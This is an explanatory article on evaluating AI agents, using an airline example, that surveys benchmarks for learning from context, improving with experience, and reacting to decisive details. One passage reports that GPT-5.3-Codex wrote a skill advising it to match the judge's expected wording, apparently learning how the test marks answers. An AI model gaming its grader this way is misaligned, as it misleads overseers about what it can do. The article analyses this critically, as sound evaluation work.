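Each task has a rubric with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. In one task, the context is the technical documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out the documented request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or the destination. The answer met two of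 the four criteria, so it got no credit.

To check that the tasks depended on the contexts, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and gave these to GPT-5.1, the best-performing model they tested. It solved 0.9% of them, compared with 23.7% of the full set when it had the contexts.

That was the highest score in February 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%, GPT-5.2 at 18.1%, and seven other models at between 13.2% and 17.8%. The models did worst on tasks that required them to infer a law from data or work within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. Most models solved roughly 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but 5–10% of those with more than 32,000. An airline whose agent receives the whole policy file should therefore test the agent with the whole file, not with just the paragraph that changed.

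Scores have risen slowly since then. In May, the Aggregate Digest (2026) reported GPT-5.4 in first place with 27.9%. In September, *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reported 27.6% for Tencent's Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi-K3. In October, the best published result cited in *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) was 28.1%, for GPT-5.1 with an additional scaffold. None of these figures covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so they don't show what the strongest current models can do.

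Scores are comparable only if the same model judged the answers. The official judge is GPT-5.1. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 instead, and under that judge GPT-5.4 scored 3.7% and no model exceeded 7%.

Models that score 28% may still learn most of what they read. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one criterion. About three quarters of those misses concerned local requirements, such as a prescribed label, a special case or the order of steps, rather than the facts in the answer. The requirements were mostly fair, since 95.5% of such criteria could be traced to the context or the task, but fewer than a quarter could be inferred from the user's question alone.

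The scaffold that reached 28.1% addresses this problem by having the model list the requirements it finds in the context, then write an answer, check it against the list and repair it. None of the twelve other methods, including several that help a model find relevant passages, gained even one percentage point. The airline could try the scaffold's approach by having its agent list the conditions of a fare before changing the booking.

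Tencent's CL-bench has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of its tasks a capable person would solve under the same all-or-nothing rule. Dou and colleagues explain that the specialists who wrote the material would be biased test-takers, and that other people may lack the background to understand it.

### Making the material new

The airline's three ways of making material new involve trade-offs. Recent documents are realistic and cost little, but they stop being new once a later model has trained on them. Invented rules stay new for longer, but a language model may not be the best choice to write them. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports that contexts written by language models tended to be logically simple and very similar to each other.

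Altering a real document keeps its complexity. That team had a model rename people and organisations, change numbers, renumber sections and shuffle lists in public documents. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. After the standard was rewritten, the model's score without the document fell to nearly zero, because what it remembered no longer matched the text.

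Altered rules also show whether an agent relies on memory. Suppose many airlines let passengers cancel free of charge within 24 hours of booking. If the invented fare has the same rule, an agent that ignores the document will still get the answer right. The tester should change the limit, for example to nine hours, and include a cancellation request made twelve hours after booking. Some test rules should have no familiar counterpart, so that the tester can compare results on the two kinds of rule. An agent that fails only on altered rules is probably having trouble setting aside what it already knows.

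New names and numbers don't necessarily make a new kind of task. ARC Prize checks its games for similarity by writing programs to solve them. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games are probably too similar. This test is lenient, because even two copies of the same game would only just fail it, with one solution exactly half as long as the two joined together. The idea is still useful for other tasks. If ten test fares differ only in the size of the fee, one short program that takes the fee as an input can handle them all, so the tester has only one new rule.

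### Proving that it is new

The basic check is to run the same tasks with and without the document. The 0.9% result for Tencent's CL-bench is reassuring, but the all-or-nothing rule makes this control easier to pass. A model might already know most of the facts and still fail because only the document states the required format. Comparing the share of criteria met in each condition is more informative.

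*Learning to Learn from Context* does this when selecting training material. If p₊ is the share of criteria that an answer meets with the document and p₋ the share without it, a question has to satisfy three conditions:

p₊ ≥ 0.60, p₋ ≤ 0.30 and p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40

A question about the airline's new fare would pass if the model scored 85% with the document and 20% without it. It would fail at 85% and 50% because the model could guess too much of the answer, and at 65% and 28% because the document would add only 37 points. The limit for p₋ is above zero because an answer can meet some criteria, such as a polite tone, without the document. In the study, 32.5% of the questions failed on the first attempt.

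The first condition makes sense for training data, but in a test it would remove the questions that models find hardest, so a tester should not copy it unchanged. To check that a task is solvable, the airline can instead give the document to two employees who have not seen the new rule, much as ARC Prize requires two people to finish each game. The limits on p₋ and on the difference also need care. Every question needs a low p₋, but a small difference may only mean that the agent failed to learn the rule, which is what the test should detect.

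### Keeping it new

Even private tests can lose their novelty. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC puzzle set, ARC Prize found that the model, in its reasoning, translated the numbers in a grid into the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. This doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, but a developer can raise the score without a leak by generating millions of similar puzzles and training on the solutions. ARC Prize responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

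Tencent's CL-bench is more exposed to training contamination because Tencent Hunyuan's official project page, *CL-bench family*, links to the complete datasets, including the tasks and rubrics. The control without contexts tested GPT-5.1 in early 2026, so it provides no evidence about a model that trained on those files afterwards. Anyone reporting a score for a newer model should rerun the control on that model.

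Training on similar material can also raise the score without using the test itself. *Learning to Learn from Context* trained a model with 35 billion parameters on about 10,000 synthetic examples covering 16 of the benchmark's 18 subject areas, and used the benchmark's official judging prompt in the last stage of training. The model's score rose from 13.7% to 24.6%, slightly above the 23.9% of the much larger model that had written the example answers. It also improved by 5.4 points on a companion test based on everyday material such as group chats, and on several tests of reasoning and instruction-following. The training evidently taught it something general, but a buyer who sees only the 24.6% can't tell how much of that performance would carry over to an airline's fare rules.

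One way to check for memorised questions is to produce a second set and compare the scores. *Grid-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict changes in simple grid worlds, generated new cases from different random starting values. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 160 of 384 correctly in the first set and 154 in the second, while Claude 5 Sonnet answered 103 and 98. A sharp drop would have suggested that the models depended on particular cases. The similar scores don't rule out practice on the same kind of problem, because the same generator produced both sets.

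The airline can avoid much of this by using its own unpublished rules. When its pricing team drafts a new fare, the tester can write the requests and correct outcomes before the fare goes on sale, run the agent on them once and record the model version. If the tests run through a provider's API, the airline should first check that the contract forbids training on its data. After the fare is published, the tester can reuse the requests to check whether a later release handles it correctly, but the next test of adaptation needs another unpublished fare.

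## Testing whether a system improves with experience

The airline also needs to know whether its agent gets better over weeks of handling a new fare. The simplest check is to compare the agent's success rate on the first 50 and last 50 of 200 requests, but that rate can rise without any learning.

An agent's success rate can rise without any learning if later requests are easier. For example, an agent that never learns might always complete 95% of changes for single passengers and 60% of changes for groups. If 25 of the first 50 requests come from groups, its expected success rate is 77.5%. If only 10 of the last 50 do, the expected rate is 88%, a rise of 10.5 points that comes entirely from the easier mix. If group requests became more common instead, the same effect could hide real learning. A high score throughout doesn't prove learning either, because a strong model may handle the requests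 well from the start and gain nothing from experience.

### Subtracting the score without experience

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both problems by running the same system on the same tasks in two ways. In a stateful run, the system keeps what it learned from earlier tasks. In a stateless run, it starts afresh on every task. If a_t is its score on task t with experience and b_t its score without, then

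gain on task t = a_t − b_t

Whatever makes a task easy or hard for the system affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. To compare results across different kinds of task, the researchers divide the average gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the stateless score and the maximum. With A and B as the average scores with and without experience, and M as the maximum:

normalized gain = (A − B) / (M − B)

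The table works through two systems on a task with a maximum of 0.90:

| Without experience | With experience | Gain | Headroom | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10% |

The system that starts at 0.40 learns more, but the one that starts at 0.70 still does the job better. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report normalized reward, which measures every system against the same baseline, GPT-5.4's stateless score. If that baseline were 0.50, the first system would have a normalized reward of 12.5% and the second 55%.

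Dividing the improvement by the headroom lets a system that starts at 95% show a large gain, which a difference in percentage points cannot do. It also magnifies chance differences when the headroom is small. If a system scores 0.88 without experience and the maximum is 0.90, a chance rise of 0.01 counts as a normalized gain of 50%.

Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with experience but only once without it. On each task, their margins of error for the score and the gain are identical, which means they treated the stateless score as exact. That score has its own random error, so the true uncertainty of the gains is larger than the published figures.

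### What a learning task needs

Continual Learning Bench has six series of tasks, with 301 tasks in all. They cover database questions, bug fixes, radio monitoring, disease forecasts, sales forecasts and poker. Each series had to meet three conditions:

- **Headroom.** Systems must start well below the maximum, because the work depends on facts that no model could have picked up in training.
- **Shared structure.** The tasks must have something in common that a system can discover and use again, such as the habits of a poker opponent.
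- **A way to learn.** Earlier tasks must produce information that helps with later ones, such as error messages or test results.

A string of questions from an ordinary benchmark would usually not meet these conditions, because its designers choose varied, independent questions. Two or three specialists also judged whether the work in each series was realistic and whether a system with memory would do better at it.

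The bug-fixing series is the least convincing of the six. Its 19 repairs come from an existing benchmark and involve two public Python projects, so the code may already be in the models' training data. Most systems improved little on it.

The airline's 200 requests might also not meet the conditions. If the policy file fully explains the new fare, the agent has little to discover. The undocumented payment tool that rejects a certain kind of card is a better test, provided that enough requests involve such cards. If only two of the 200 do, the agent can learn the rule from the first and apply it only to the second.

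### A database that changes halfway

In the database series, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. It doesn't get a description of the database, which has abbreviated column names and inconsistent formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

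1 − (queries used / 15)

One question asks for the number of verified purchases in the electronics data. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent that has to find them again might need three queries and would score 0.80.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, averaged 0.55 with experience and 0.21 without, a normalized gain of about 44%. That was the best result on this series. When the same model simply kept its conversation history, much of its gain came from avoiding failures, because it often scored zero without that history.

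After question 20, the researchers change the database to introduce concept drift, a change in the environment that makes some earlier learning false. They add a new column with updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place, so a query that worked before still runs but returns an outdated price. They also rename one table, split the dates in another into year and month, and add a column that is only 70% complete. Much of the rest stays the same, so an agent that discards everything it has learned will do unnecessary work.

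The airline can copy this design by raising the fee for the new fare after request 100 while the payment tool keeps rejecting the same cards. The tester should calculate the gain separately for each period and each rule. Suppose the agent handles 70% of fee-related requests correctly without its notes in both periods. With its notes, it handles 85% correctly before the change, a gain of 15 points, and 55% afterwards, a loss of 15 points. If both periods contain the same number of these requests, the overall gain is zero, which hides both the agent's learning and its failure to drop the old fee.

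Asawa and colleagues similarly separate the gain on the first task after each change from the gain on later tasks. If a series has only one change, the first gain is measured on just one task per run. The airline would get a steadier estimate by measuring the gain over the first 20 requests after the change.

### What the systems gained

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history had the highest normalized gain, 25.4%. The same model in Claude Code reached 23.9%, a difference well within the margin of error, and the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists both at 24.1%.

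The maximum score on the database series requires a correct answer to every question without any exploratory queries, which is hardly possible on the first question. Nobody has measured how much of the headroom a perfect learner could capture, so the 25.4% also doesn't mean that the system learned only a quarter of what it could have.

Five systems used GPT-5.4 with different ways of keeping experience:

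| How the system keeps experience | Normalized gain | Cost of one run of all six series |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, which condenses long conversations | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
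| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The figures support this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 gained as much as plain history at the same cost. Its normalized reward was lower, however (15.1% against 20.1%). The longest series has 120 tasks, while the airline handles 2,000 changes a day, far too many to keep in one conversation. The airline will therefore need some way to select or condense what the agent remembers, and the results suggest that this step can lose much of the benefit.

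Memory sometimes made results worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard bet) without experience but 115 with its notepad. In the database series, systems often kept wrong conclusions from early questions even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

Other systems gave too much weight to the latest result. In the sales series, one agent forecast that a shop would sell 228 king-size bed frames in 2039, then raised the forecast to 499 one round later. Agents can also fail to use helpful notes. In a series on an invented disease, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients after each study. By the fifteenth study, it had seen earlier evidence about groups that the current data did not cover. But it dismissed 28 of those groups as belonging to some other study, gave them all the same estimate and scored almost nothing.

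Experience may save time without improving the final result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on research tasks with a deadline, comparing runs that kept their state from earlier tasks with runs that were reset. A quarter of the way through, the agents with experience led the reset runs by an average of 24.0 points. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. A tester who looked only at final scores would have found almost no learning. Faster correct bookings are valuable to the airline, especially when a storm has created a queue, so the tester should record how long each request takes as well as its result.

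### Which other tests isolate learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer professional tasks. More than 50 specialists wrote the 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one task, an agent maintains an old processor design. It compares the design with a newer version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a repair, checks security and writes a notice for customers, using its earlier findings as it goes. To pass a level and unlock the next, the agent must meet every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. It keeps its notes across all 120 tasks.

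The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished 28 of the 120 tasks. The 47.7% score does not separate learning from prior skill. A failed level ends the task and the remaining levels count as failures, so an agent that learned nothing and had a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would also clear about 47% of all levels.

Pass rates at successive levels don't show whether a system improves with experience either. The median system passed level 2 in 55% of cases where it had passed level 1, and level 5 in 80% of cases where it had passed level 4. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this increase could come from selection rather than learning, because only tasks that had gone well so far reached level 5.

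In one version of the exam, agents had a single attempt at each level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which part of the checklist it had missed and could try once more. The median system cleared 5.3 percentage points more levels with the second attempt. That difference measures the value of feedback and another try, not of experience carried over from earlier tasks. The researchers note that measuring the value of that experience would take a matched run that resets the agent's knowledge before each task.

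*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. Three models worked through each series in order and, as a control, also did each task independently, with history and notes cleared. After every task in the ordered run, the agent received feedback and could write or revise a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. The average score rose by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16%, and 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field improved.

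The design separates the benefit of the ordered run from the model's prior ability, but that benefit combines the effects of history, feedback and the skills the agent writes. To isolate the effect of the skills, Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three fields with history and feedback but no skill-writing. The average score was 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with history and feedback, and 0.582 when the agent also maintained skills. Skill-writing therefore added no overall benefit, although it tended to help on tasks that needed an exact answer and to hurt on open-ended ones.

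Some of what the agents learned was probably how the test marks answers. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the expected answer exactly on 32% of one group of healthcare tasks when it did them independently and 86% when it did them in sequence. One of its skills for financial questions includes advice to match the judge's expected wording style. Learning a required format is still learning and would help an agent whose employer has strict forms, but it is weak evidence that the agent understands the work better.

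The tasks also come from existing benchmarks, so a strong model may need no experience to solve them. By one estimate, only 35.5% of the main skills that a typical task required had come up in earlier tasks. A small gain may therefore mean that there was little to learn.

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked directly that tasks left room for improvement. They accepted a task only if an agent without instructions failed at least half of ten attempts at each version, and an agent with human-written instructions, or skills, succeeded at least once. They then had various models write skills and tested them all with the same agent, powered by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent completed 10.2% of tasks without skills, 74.5% with the human-written skills and 38.8% with the best set of model-written skills. The model-written set produced about 45% as much improvement as the human-written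 skills. This calculation has the same form as normalized gain, but its upper limit is a score that an agent has achieved.

Using one agent throughout controls for its prior ability, but the instructions can contain knowledge that the model writing them already had. Skills written in one pass, before the model attempted the task, produced an average success rate of 30.4%, compared with 31.1% for skills the model revised after trying the task. Most of the improvement over the 10.2% baseline therefore required no experience. An airline can make the same check by having the model write its notes from the policy file alone, before it handles any requests.

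The newest models have had less of this kind of testing. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares eleven of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. But it uses only three models (Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini) to compare ways of handling past experience, one of which is to discard the history between attempts.

### Task order and cost

An agent that meets a misleading case early may write a bad rule and follow it for the rest of the run. The order of tasks can therefore decide which system looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) gave several learning methods the same five practice tasks in three different orders and kept everything else the same. A different method scored highest in each order. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) likewise found that shuffling the practice tasks changed how well agents later scored on HumanEval using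 the memory built from those tasks.

Shuffling is expensive because every new order requires a complete run. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) gives this as a reason for using one fixed order in most of its experiments, and Zhao and colleagues also used a single order. With feedback, their best system cost $721 and took 59 hours of working time. A matched control would add another run for each of the 17 systems they tested.

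For series with concept drift, Asawa and colleagues compromise by shuffling tasks only within each period, so that no agent meets a new rule before it takes effect. For the airline, five shuffled stateful runs and five stateless runs, each of 200 requests, would cost about $880 at $0.44 a request, the median cost for the *τ-bench* airline tasks. The stateful runs would probably cost more than this estimate, because the agent has to process its accumulated notes or history with each request. They also take longer, because each request has to wait for the one before it, whereas stateless requests can run in parallel. If a request takes three minutes, a stateful run lasts ten hours.

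### Feedback in the test and at work

In most of these tests, the agent quickly receives reliable feedback on its mistakes. In *ContinualSkillBench*, it receives a score after each task and, for open-ended answers, a breakdown by criterion. An airline's agent would rarely get such clear feedback. A passenger who is overcharged may not complain for three weeks, and one who receives a refund by mistake may never mention it.

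The quality of feedback can determine whether an agent improves. In one *SkillLearnBench* experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised its skills over four rounds. Its success rate rose briefly and then fell sharply when it reviewed only its own attempts, but kept rising when it could question a teacher model that had seen the human-written skills. That experiment covered only one model and one category of task. In the main comparison across six models, skills written with a teacher's help did slightly worse on average than those from self-review, so outside feedback does not guarantee improvement. Results from a test that supplies a well-informed teacher also will not predict how an agent learns without one.

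The tester should give the agent only the feedback it will have in service, with the same delays. If staff review one request in twenty, the agent gets ten corrections in a run of 200, along with any error messages from its tools and replies from passengers. A second run with a correction after every mistake would show how much the airline could gain from reviewing more cases. If the success rate rises by 2 points with ten corrections and by 12 points with full feedback, the agent can learn but will get too little feedback in service.

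### Moving lessons to another model or setting

Notes that help one agent may not help another. Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, had a strong model turn agents' successes and failures into short playbooks. They then gave the playbooks, unchanged, to other models and tried them on other kinds of work. Part of the study used TAU2-Bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, with customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

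The researchers tested 135 combinations of playbook, model and type of work. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only one effect was statistically significant, a gain of 9.7 points when a smaller model received a telecoms playbook for telecoms work. On average, playbooks did 1.7 points better on the type of work they came from than on other types. Most individual effects were too uncertain to show whether the playbook helped or hurt.

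In one combination, a telecoms playbook lowered a small model's success rate on airline tasks from 15.6% to 8.7%. Generic advice of the same length left it at 14.4%, which suggests that the playbook's content caused the drop rather than the longer prompt. In one task, the playbook's procedure for complaints led the agent to send an unnecessary certificate, and its success rate fell from 62% to 12%. The overall drop was not statistically significant after correction, and the models were much weaker than today's leading ones, so these figures illustrate how a playbook might do harm but do not measure the risk for a current system.

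A playbook can also stop working well when only the model's context limit changes. Lin and colleagues took a web research playbook derived from runs with a 32,000-token limit and used it with a 128,000-token limit. One model's average searches per task rose from 5.9 to 15.7, and it repeated identical searches far more often.

When the provider replaces the airline's model, the gain measured with the old model no longer applies. The tester should run the new model without notes, with the old agent's notes, and with notes it has built up itself. If it completes 88% of requests without notes and 84% with the old ones, the airline should delete the old notes before launch. If the old notes raise the rate to 91%, the new agent can start with them, but the tester should still check requests that depend on recently changed rules, because the overall rate can rise even if a few outdated notes cause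 errors every time the agent follows them.

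## Testing whether a system acts on the details of a situation

The agent that put an 11-year-old on a late connection had the rule about unaccompanied children but did not act on her date of birth. A tester can catch this kind of failure with pairs of requests that differ in one detail.

### Both versions have to be right

Suppose the airline cancels a flight and can offer either a connection that arrives tonight or a direct flight tomorrow morning. A 41-year-old who wants to arrive as soon as possible should get the connection, and an 11-year-old travelling alone should get the direct flight. The tester writes one request and changes only the date of birth. The agent passes the pair only if it handles both versions correctly. With n pairs, and a_i and b_i equal to 1 if the agent gets the first and second version of pair i right and 0 otherwise:

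pair score = (a_1 × b_1 + a_2 × b_2 + … + a_n × b_n) / n

An agent that never checks the date of birth books the connection every time. If each pair of cases has one adult and one child, the agent is right about every adult and wrong about every child, so it gets 50% of the cases right but none of the pairs. *τ-bench* and most other tests count single cases, so they would give this agent half marks even though it cannot adjust its decision to the passenger's age.

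The all-or-nothing rule comes from tests of language understanding, where *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applied it to small groups of nearly identical questions. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) worked out the range of pair scores possible for a given accuracy. If an agent gets c of the 2n cases right, it has completed at least c − n pairs (or zero, if that is negative) and at most c / 2. With 100 pairs and 150 correct cases, the agent may have completed from 50 to 75 pairs.

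*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for models that choose from a fixed list of options and give each option a probability. In one pair of questions, a product qualifies only if its price plus shipping is less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. A shipping fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, and a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85. Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first version and 0.84 in the second, so it answered yes to both, although the product doesn't qualify in the second.

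Across 2,400 yes-or-no pairs, that model gave "yes" a higher probability in the version where it was correct 92.3% of the time, but got both answers right in only 74.1% of pairs. The detail often affected its probabilities too weakly to change its decision. Two models of the same size, only 2.6 points apart on a set of public tests, had pair scores of 70.1% and 44.2%. Zhuang and colleagues include their own models in the comparison. Also, a pair that depends on one hundredth of a krona tests arithmetic as well as attention to detail. Even so, pair scores are useful for distinguishing models that perform similarly on ordinary tests.

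A badly written pair can let the agent choose the right action without checking the detail being tested. If every child's message mentions that her mother will collect her, the agent can react to that phrase instead of checking the date of birth. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) guards against this with 540 pairs in which selected surface features are identical, so a rule based only on those features cannot tell the versions apart. The correct actions need checking too. For each kind of task in *DecisionPivot*, someone who had not read the program that generated the cases wrote a second program to solve them, and the two programs agreed on every answer. At the airline, one employee can write the pairs and another can work out the correct action for each version from the policy.

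### Missed changes and needless changes

In the other kind of pair, the detail should make no difference. The passenger is 41 in both versions, but in one she is flying to a wedding and in the other to a trade fair. The agent passes if it takes the same action both times. The tester should also note whether the action was right, because an agent can be consistently wrong. (Rewording a message without changing the situation is a separate test, of consistency.)

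Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs of each kind on three agents. In every failed relevant pair, the agent took the same action twice:

| Agent | Relevant changes: both versions right | Missed changes | Irrelevant changes: same action | Needless changes | All pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every detail | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Slow to react | 80 | 20 | 95 | 5 | 87.5% |
| Quick to react | 95 | 5 | 80 | 20 | 87.5% |

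The last two agents have the same overall score, but they would cause different problems. If the rates in the table hold for the airline's ten or so unaccompanied children a day, the slow agent mishandles two a day and the quick agent one every two days. Suppose also that 600 requests a day mention something unusual but irrelevant, and that each needless change hands the case to staff for three minutes. The quick agent creates 120 extra cases a day, which take staff six hours, and the slow agent creates 30, which take an hour and a half. An airline would probably accept the extra work to protect the children, but it can make that choice only if the tester reports the two kinds of error separately.

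Agents also act differently when nothing in the case has changed. If the quick agent acts differently in 15 of 100 exact repeats of a case, most of its 20 needless changes may be random variation rather than responses to the irrelevant details. The tester therefore needs to run some identical pairs as a control.

### Professional rules as an answer key

The airline's written policy determines what to do about the 11-year-old. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) similarly uses professional standards to test how models apply honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. It draws on 24 documents, mostly codes of conduct. For each combination of value and profession, it records what the value normally requires, to whom the professional owes it, and any documented exceptions. For example, a doctor may temporarily withhold information if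 disclosing it would cause the patient serious harm. A lawyer owes honesty to the court first and has no equal duty to volunteer bad news to the client.

The main set has 107 scenarios, some of which test the limits of an exception. For example, a solicitor may sometimes act without a client's instructions. In one version, the client is unconscious in hospital and a filing that clearly protects them is due today, so the solicitor should file. In another, the client has missed two calls, nothing is due and the solicitor has not tried email, so the solicitor should keep trying to reach the client. In a third version, which is close to the boundary, a deadline is approaching, the client has been out of reach for two days, and the last instruction no longer looks best.

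Twelve models answered every scenario ten times, and three language models judged the answers against the documents. The average score was 95.9%, with half credit for partly correct answers. In 3.5% of answers to the scenarios about exceptions, the model missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3% it used one that did not. Model judges can also miss details. *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (Habicht, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on restaurant recommendations with a planted fault, such as a restaurant that was closed.

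A second experiment changed details that should not matter. Naming the profession outright, or asking the model to decide instead of advise, moved the average score by about one point. But models averaged 93.7% when the consequences were serious and 83.4% when they were minor, even though Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept both versions on the same side of any threshold in the professional rules.

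Whether models did worse at high or low stakes depended on the value being tested. A doctor has to be open with a patient whether an omission has serious or minor consequences, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% on medical honesty at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes. On medical confidentiality, neither version was serious enough to justify disclosure, yet ten of the twelve models did worse at high stakes. Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes and 30.0% at high stakes. Models seem to disclose more readily as the consequences become more serious, whatever the rule requires.

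The gap was 20 points or less in 101 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value, so the large shifts were concentrated in the other 43. One of the largest gaps, on protecting institutional secrets in national security, disappeared when GPT-5.6 Luna was the only judge. No doctor, lawyer or other professional from the four fields checked the scenarios, and the twelve models do not include the strongest current ones, such as GPT-6 Astra. The effect may therefore be a different size in the airline's agent, but the tester can use the same design. If the agent discovers that the airline has overcharged a passenger, it should say so whether the amount is $4 or $400, and the tester can write that pair of scenarios in a few minutes.

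### Urgency as an answer key

*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,914 short stories, each about someone torn between two roles. In one, the narrator's sister has just lost her job, and colleagues at work are waiting for an answer. The model has to choose which role the narrator should put first. Each of the 1,546 pairs of roles appears in nine stories, one for each combination of three levels of urgency for each role.

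For a given role, let p_high be the share of stories in which the model chooses it when its situation is the more urgent one, p_equal the share when both are equally urgent, and p_low the share when it is less urgent. A model that follows urgency alone would have shares of 1, 0.5 and 0. The sensitivity score adds up the squared distances from those values, averages them over all pairs of roles and multiplies by 100:

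sensitivity score = 100 × average of [(p_high − 1)² + (p_equal − 0.5)² + p_low²]

Lower scores are better, despite the metric's name. A model that follows urgency perfectly scores 0, one that chooses by coin toss scores 50, one that applies a fixed ranking of roles scores 125, and one that always picks the less urgent role scores 225. The ten models scored between 72.06 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 85.63 (an untuned version of OLMo2), and Shin and colleagues conclude that all of them did worse than chance.

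That conclusion is too strong, because the formula gives a fixed preference a worse score than random choice. A model that follows urgency for half of the role pairs and a fixed ranking for the other half scores 62.5, worse than the coin's 50. But it picks the more urgent role in 75% of the stories where urgency differs, compared with 50% for the coin. The reference value of 50 also assumes an unlimited number of tosses. Each share is calculated from three stories per pair of roles, so if a model answers each story once, a coin would score about 75 on average, close to the models' scores.

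The evidence that models have fixed preferences is stronger. GPT-4.1 chose a role somewhat more often as the role became more urgent, but it usually chose its favourite roles regardless of urgency. An irrelevant detail also changed its choices. When the same stories were used but the question began "As a man", the weight it gave to family roles rose from 16.3% to 26.7%. With "As a woman", the weight rose only to 18.6%. The airline could run a similar check by changing the passenger's title from Mr to Ms.

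### When a detail is missing

*ContextAdapt* and *RoleConflictBench* put the details that decide the answer into the text, and *ContextAdapt* also instructed models not to hand the decision back. Passengers are less helpful. One might write only "please move me to Friday morning", and the right response depends on what else is true:

| Situation | Right behaviour |
|---|---|
| One flight leaves that morning | Change the booking without asking |
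| The fare allows changes only before check-in | Look up whether she has checked in |
| Two flights leave that morning at different prices | Ask which one she wants |
| She adds that her sister's booking number will follow in a minute | Wait, then rebook both together |

Together, these cases catch agents that always assume and agents that always ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask for clarification. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague or complete. The first figure is not enough on its own, because an agent that always asked would score 100% while asking needless questions of passengers whose requests were clear. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a benchmark that penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask for help.

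Testers can measure how much asking questions helps an agent by using the method of *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for questioning the user. If the airline's agent completes 90% of full requests, 60% of incomplete ones without the tool and 81% with it, asking recovers 21 of the 30 percentage points lost to the missing information. *LHAW* also varies how much of a burden the agent believes a question to be, which matters for an agent instructed not to bother passengers.

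Current agents seldom ask users for clarification, and when they do, they often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users, who tended to leave out requirements when they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that all models asked across the benchmark, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. When agents did ask about an omitted requirement on the information tasks, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases. The simulated users contributed to these failures, because 78% of their answers added details that were not in the task.

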